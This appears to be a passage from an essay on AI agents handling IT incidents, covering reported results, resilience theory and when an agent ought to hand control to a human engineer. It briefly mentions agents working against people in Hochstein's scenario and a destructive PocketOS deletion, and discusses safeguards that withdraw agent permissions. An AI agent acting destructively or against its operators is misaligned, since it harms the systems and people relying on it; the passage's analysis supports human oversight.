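Of the several companies that have measured how agents perform in real incidents, Microsoft saw the largest improvement, in a cloud network with more than 12 million devices and about 3,000 incidents a day. *From Reactive to Autonomous* (Malik, 2026) reports that common incidents took 10.2 hours to resolve on average before the agents were introduced, while those the agents resolved alone took 5 minutes. The agents resolved 96.6 per cent of "qualified" incidents without a person. Over six months, the company expanded their work from 12 categories of incident to 47.

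These figures don't compare the same incidents with and without agents. The company chose categories that suited the agents, and the 5-minute figure excludes incidents that people had to finish. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026), a companion paper, says that new and rare kinds of failure still need human expertise.

Malik also reports that the agents caused no incidents in the two most severe classes. If that record covers the six months of expansion, it is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate as high as one severe incident every two months. Hochstein's scenario could be serious even if it happened no more often than that.

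Other results are smaller. *Diviner* (2026) examined several thousand incidents in a large computing infrastructure. When engineers used the agent, the median time from detecting an incident to containing it was about a third of what it was without the agent, and the estimated engineering effort before containment was about 15 per cent lower, though engineers may have used the agent more on incidents that suited it. Salesforce reports that response time for its most common incidents fell by 70 to 80 per cent with agents that prepare repairs for people to start with a single click. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* describes two more systems, KRCA, which cut the time needed to find a cause by 77.3 per cent, and XiHe, which cut it by 25.8 per cent. The review cautions that every such report comes from the operator that built the agent, and that nobody has replicated the results independently.

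The speed of a response also depends on which decisions are left to people. In Somarouthu's main example, an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, and the agent produced a diagnosis in 13 minutes and 35 seconds. The engineer on call read it and chose what to do. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026) makes a similar distinction based on his work as a reliability engineer at Anthropic. He finds Claude excellent at reading logs but still prone to confuse correlation with causation.

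Tighter permissions reduce the damage an agent can do, but they can also prevent an unusual repair. *Deploy, Calibrate, Monitor, Heal -- No Human Required* (2026) describes an agent that maintains a search database. After an 18-hour outage caused by a problem outside the database software, its developers gave it access to the underlying machine. The agent has since completed 300 successful runs of about 150 seconds each, but that count doesn't show how often it fails or what damage it could do with the wider access.

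This evidence suggests that agents handle the first response to familiar faults well. Such faults are mostly clear or complicated situations, so we can infer little from the results about how agents behave in chaotic ones.

### Keeping something in reserve

*Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) presents a theory of what happens when a system meets a surprise it wasn't built for. Every system has finite resources and will sooner or later face events outside its normal range. A brittle system suddenly collapses at that point. Graceful extensibility is the ability to stretch further by bringing in new resources, changing priorities or working differently, as a hospital's emergency department does after a mass casualty event.

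The quantity to watch is the capacity for maneuver, which is a system's remaining ability to respond. Saturation occurs when current demands have used up all of this capacity. The risk of saturation depends on how the remaining capacity compares with the demands of present and coming events. A shop may therefore be close to collapse even while all its services respond normally, if the agent has already used the last spare machine.

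Woods describes three ways in which systems fail to stretch:

- They respond too slowly and run out of capacity as problems multiply, which he calls decompensation.
- Different groups work against one another, as the people and agents do in Hochstein's scenario.
- People keep using an approach that has stopped working, such as restarting a service again and again.

*Resilience is a Verb* (Woods, 2018) treats resilience as something a system does, beginning with noticing trouble early enough to adapt. The evidence comes mainly from case studies of hospitals, military history and accidents such as the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. These cases make the theory plausible, but missing reserves are easy to find after a collapse, and the theory is more useful if someone can measure them beforehand.

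### When to hand over

For some resources, the engineer can. A handover has to begin while enough capacity remains to last until the person can act effectively. If demand grows at a steady rate, this means

spare capacity ≥ growth in demand per minute × minutes the person needs

Suppose the shop's database can handle 1,000 connections and the number in use grows by 20 a minute. The engineer needs 10 minutes, including the time it takes to reach them, explain the situation and wait for the first action to take effect. The agent therefore has to call by the time 800 connections are in use. If it first tries several repairs and calls at 950, the engineer has two and a half minutes. The repairs may also use up the remaining connections, since every extra copy of the cart service opens another 20.

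When demand grows exponentially, the call has to come much earlier. Suppose the number of waiting payments doubles every 5 minutes and the payment service fails at 16,000. An engineer who needs 15 minutes must get the call at 2,000, when seven-eighths of the capacity is still free and the problem may not look urgent.

Calling the engineer this early produces false alarms, because many queues shrink without help. The company can reduce false alarms by shortening the time the engineer needs to take over, for example by having the agent keep an up-to-date summary of its changes. It can also slow the growth in demand by switching off product recommendations or pausing a discount. The agent can also alert the engineer early and pass control only if the reserve keeps shrinking.

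An experiment with a simulated aircraft supports using the reserve to time a handover. In *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy, 2019), 15 people, mostly students, took over from an autopilot after a sudden fault. They took control when they heard a sound, which came either at once, after 1.1 seconds or after 5.5 seconds. The researchers chose the 1.1-second delay by monitoring how much control capacity the aircraft had left. They measured how roughly control passed by comparing the steering error in the 10 seconds before and after the fault.

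| When the signal came | Increase in error around the fault | Error over the rest of the flight |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 82 | 354 |
| After 1.1 seconds, based on remaining capacity | 26 | 348 |
| After 5.5 seconds | 216 | 383 |

The late handover was clearly the worst, partly because the failing autopilot was still flying for most of those 10 seconds. The middle time was much better than an immediate handover at first, but the difference was negligible over the rest of the flight. The participants had practised and were waiting for the signal, and they reacted in only about a second. An engineer woken at night needs far longer, so a company can't copy these times.

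Eraslan and colleagues also tested a design in which the pilot leaves the autopilot in control but lets it fly less precisely so that it keeps its reserve. Similarly, the engineer could let the agent continue but reduce what the shop has to do.

A limit on the remaining reserve would help with Hochstein's scenario because it doesn't rely on the agent to recognise a new kind of problem. When the reserve falls to the limit, a separate program can withdraw the agent's permission to make changes and call the engineer. Malik describes a related safeguard in Microsoft's network, which automatically reduces the agents' authority in a category of incident if their repairs there fail too often. If failures rise everywhere, all the agents can fall back to giving advice.

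A general fallback can overwhelm the people who receive the work. If agents had been handling half of the network's 3,000 daily incidents, engineers would suddenly get more than 60 extra incidents an hour. The company therefore has to keep some of its engineers' time in reserve if it wants people to be able to take over. It could also withdraw the agents' authority in stages, beginning with the changes that can do the most damage.

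Such rules work only for resources that someone measures and whose limits are roughly known. Woods warns that these limits keep moving and that organisations tend to think they are further from them than they are. The rules also work only if some time passes between the first sign of trouble and the damage. The PocketOS deletion took only seconds, which was too fast for any handover.
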